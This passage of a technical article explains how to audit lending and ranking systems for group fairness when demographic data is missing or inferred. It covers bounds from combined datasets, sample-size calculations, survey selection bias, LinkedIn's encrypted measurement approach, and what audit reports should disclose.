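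For ethnicity, census figures provide a better check. The average posterior for a group in each area should rise and fall with that group's share of the population. A mismatch is a strong warning that the latent variable may not represent ethnicity. A match isn't conclusive, because the variable could be tracking wealth, which also varies by area.

### Bounds when the group is in another dataset

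An auditor may have one dataset with decisions and proxies, and another with proxies and S, but no way to link individuals. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the two datasets generally do not determine the parity gap, even with unlimited data. They do limit it. For each value w of the proxies,

$$\max\{0,\,P(\hat Y=1\mid w)+P(S=1\mid w)-1\}\le P(\hat Y=1,S=1\mid w)\le\min\{P(\hat Y=1\mid w),\,P(S=1\mid w)\}.$$

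The earlier example of a lender in two neighbourhoods shows how wide the limits can be. The auditor knows how many people from each group live in each neighbourhood and how many applicants the lender approves there, but not which group each approved applicant belongs to.

| Neighbourhood | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Approved | Approved and advantaged, fewest | Approved and advantaged, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
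| Richer | 70 | 30 | 73 | 43 | 70 |
| Poorer | 30 | 70 | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The lender approves between 43 and 97 of the 100 advantaged people, and the rest of its 100 approvals go to the disadvantaged group. The gap in favour of the advantaged group could therefore be anything from −14 to 94 percentage points. The true gap of 10 points and the probability-weighted estimate of 18 both lie within this range.

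Better proxies narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and approvals stayed the same, the gap would lie between 36 and 56 points. In their case studies, Kallus and colleagues got wide ranges for mortgage lending, with location and income as proxies for race, and narrow ones for drug dosing, with genetic proxies. The mortgage ranges narrowed only slightly when they assumed that the relationship between race and lending decisions is similar at similar incomes. They also provide confidence intervals for the endpoints, since both datasets are samples.

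The range shrinks to a single value if the proxies determine the decision. When a public dataset contains S and every feature the predictor uses, the auditor can run the predictor on it and measure the gap. The result describes the people in that dataset, who may differ from the lender's applicants.

Ramineni and colleagues searched numerically for the possible gaps. In their example, a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations, and a census table gives occupation by ethnicity. The method generates many joint distributions of all three variables that agree with both sources and computes the gap for each one. When the two sources describe different populations, the method keeps the census distribution and uses the bank's data only for how savings vary with occupation.

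They tested this on 25,000 simulated scenarios, most of them with mismatched sources, and every range contained the true value. The average of the possible gaps was nearly unbiased, with a mean error of −0.002. But the errors had a spread of 0.151, so the average could easily be off by 15 percentage points for a particular lender, which makes the range safer to report. The experiments used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

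### How many labelled people an audit needs

If the auditor can observe S directly for a random sample, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the sample size. To detect a gap Δ between approval rates p_0 and p_1 with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{\Delta^2}$$

people. For approval rates of 50% and 45%, this is about 1,560 in each group, or 3,120 in total. Other cases need different numbers:

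- If the group with the lower approval rate makes up 10% of a random sample, the total rises to about 8,600. Deliberately sampling equal numbers from both groups brings it back to 3,120.
- A five-point TPR gap at the same rates concerns only people who repay. If half of each group repays, the total is about 6,250.
- For approval rates of 10% and 5%, about 430 people per group are enough, although a five-point gap is then a much larger relative difference.

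In the smallest test by Kenfack and colleagues, 1,465 labelled people were enough to train a useful classifier. But if half of applicants were approved, an audit of the same people could reliably detect only gaps in approval rates between groups of about 8 percentage points or more.

These calculations assume that the labelled people represent their groups. If willingness to answer depends only on the group, the respondents are a random sample of each group and the measured parity gap stays correct. The measured gap can be wrong when willingness also depends on the decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. In group 1, 18% of approved applicants answer the survey but only 8% of refused applicants do, while in group 0 the response rate is the same for both. The survey would show 60% approval in both groups. Where the law allows the question, asking it before applicants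 learn the decision avoids this bias.

Selection bias in self-reported group data is hard to correct afterwards, as LinkedIn found. About 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). The company tried to remove the bias by modelling which members report this information. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was difficult to calibrate, so the company abandoned the approach.

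### Measuring gaps without sharing individual data

LinkedIn instead combines the survey answers with BISG estimates, which are based on surname and location. To keep sensitive data separate, a testing team holds the group probabilities and a product team holds the model's scores and outcomes. The system first randomizes the survey answers. With six categories, it keeps a true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), or about 60% if ε = 2, and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random.

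The two teams then match their records through encrypted identifiers. The testing team computes probability-weighted sums on the product team's encrypted values, and the product team decrypts only the totals. The system deletes the individual data afterwards. LinkedIn uses this system to test ranking systems.

An organization could use the estimates a(x) from a latent-variable model in the same kind of encrypted calculation. The encryption protects people's data but does not correct errors in the estimates.

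### What an audit report should disclose

Even with complete group data, repeating an audit can change its conclusion. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that choose between five training methods on US census data. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the chosen method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with all labels present but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The seed also affected which rows the audit sampled, so the 53.8% reflects sampling variation as well as randomness in training. A reader who saw only the 37.3% would probably attribute ordinary variation to the missing labels.

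A smaller gap can also come from treating everyone worse, which you can't tell from the gap alone. In the same experiments, setting separate thresholds to equalize error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex.

An audit that relies on incomplete or inferred groups should therefore report:

- where the group data came from, and how response rates vary with the group and the decision;
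- whether each gap compares people's reported groups or inferred ones, with a confidence interval or bounds;
- approval rates, both error rates and accuracy in each group, before and after the correction;
- how many methods and settings the analyst tried, and how much the results change when someone repeats the whole procedure;
- the number of people behind each figure, including combinations such as race and sex. Tomar leaves out combinations with fewer than 25 people, but even with 25, an approval rate of 50% has a standard error of 10 points.
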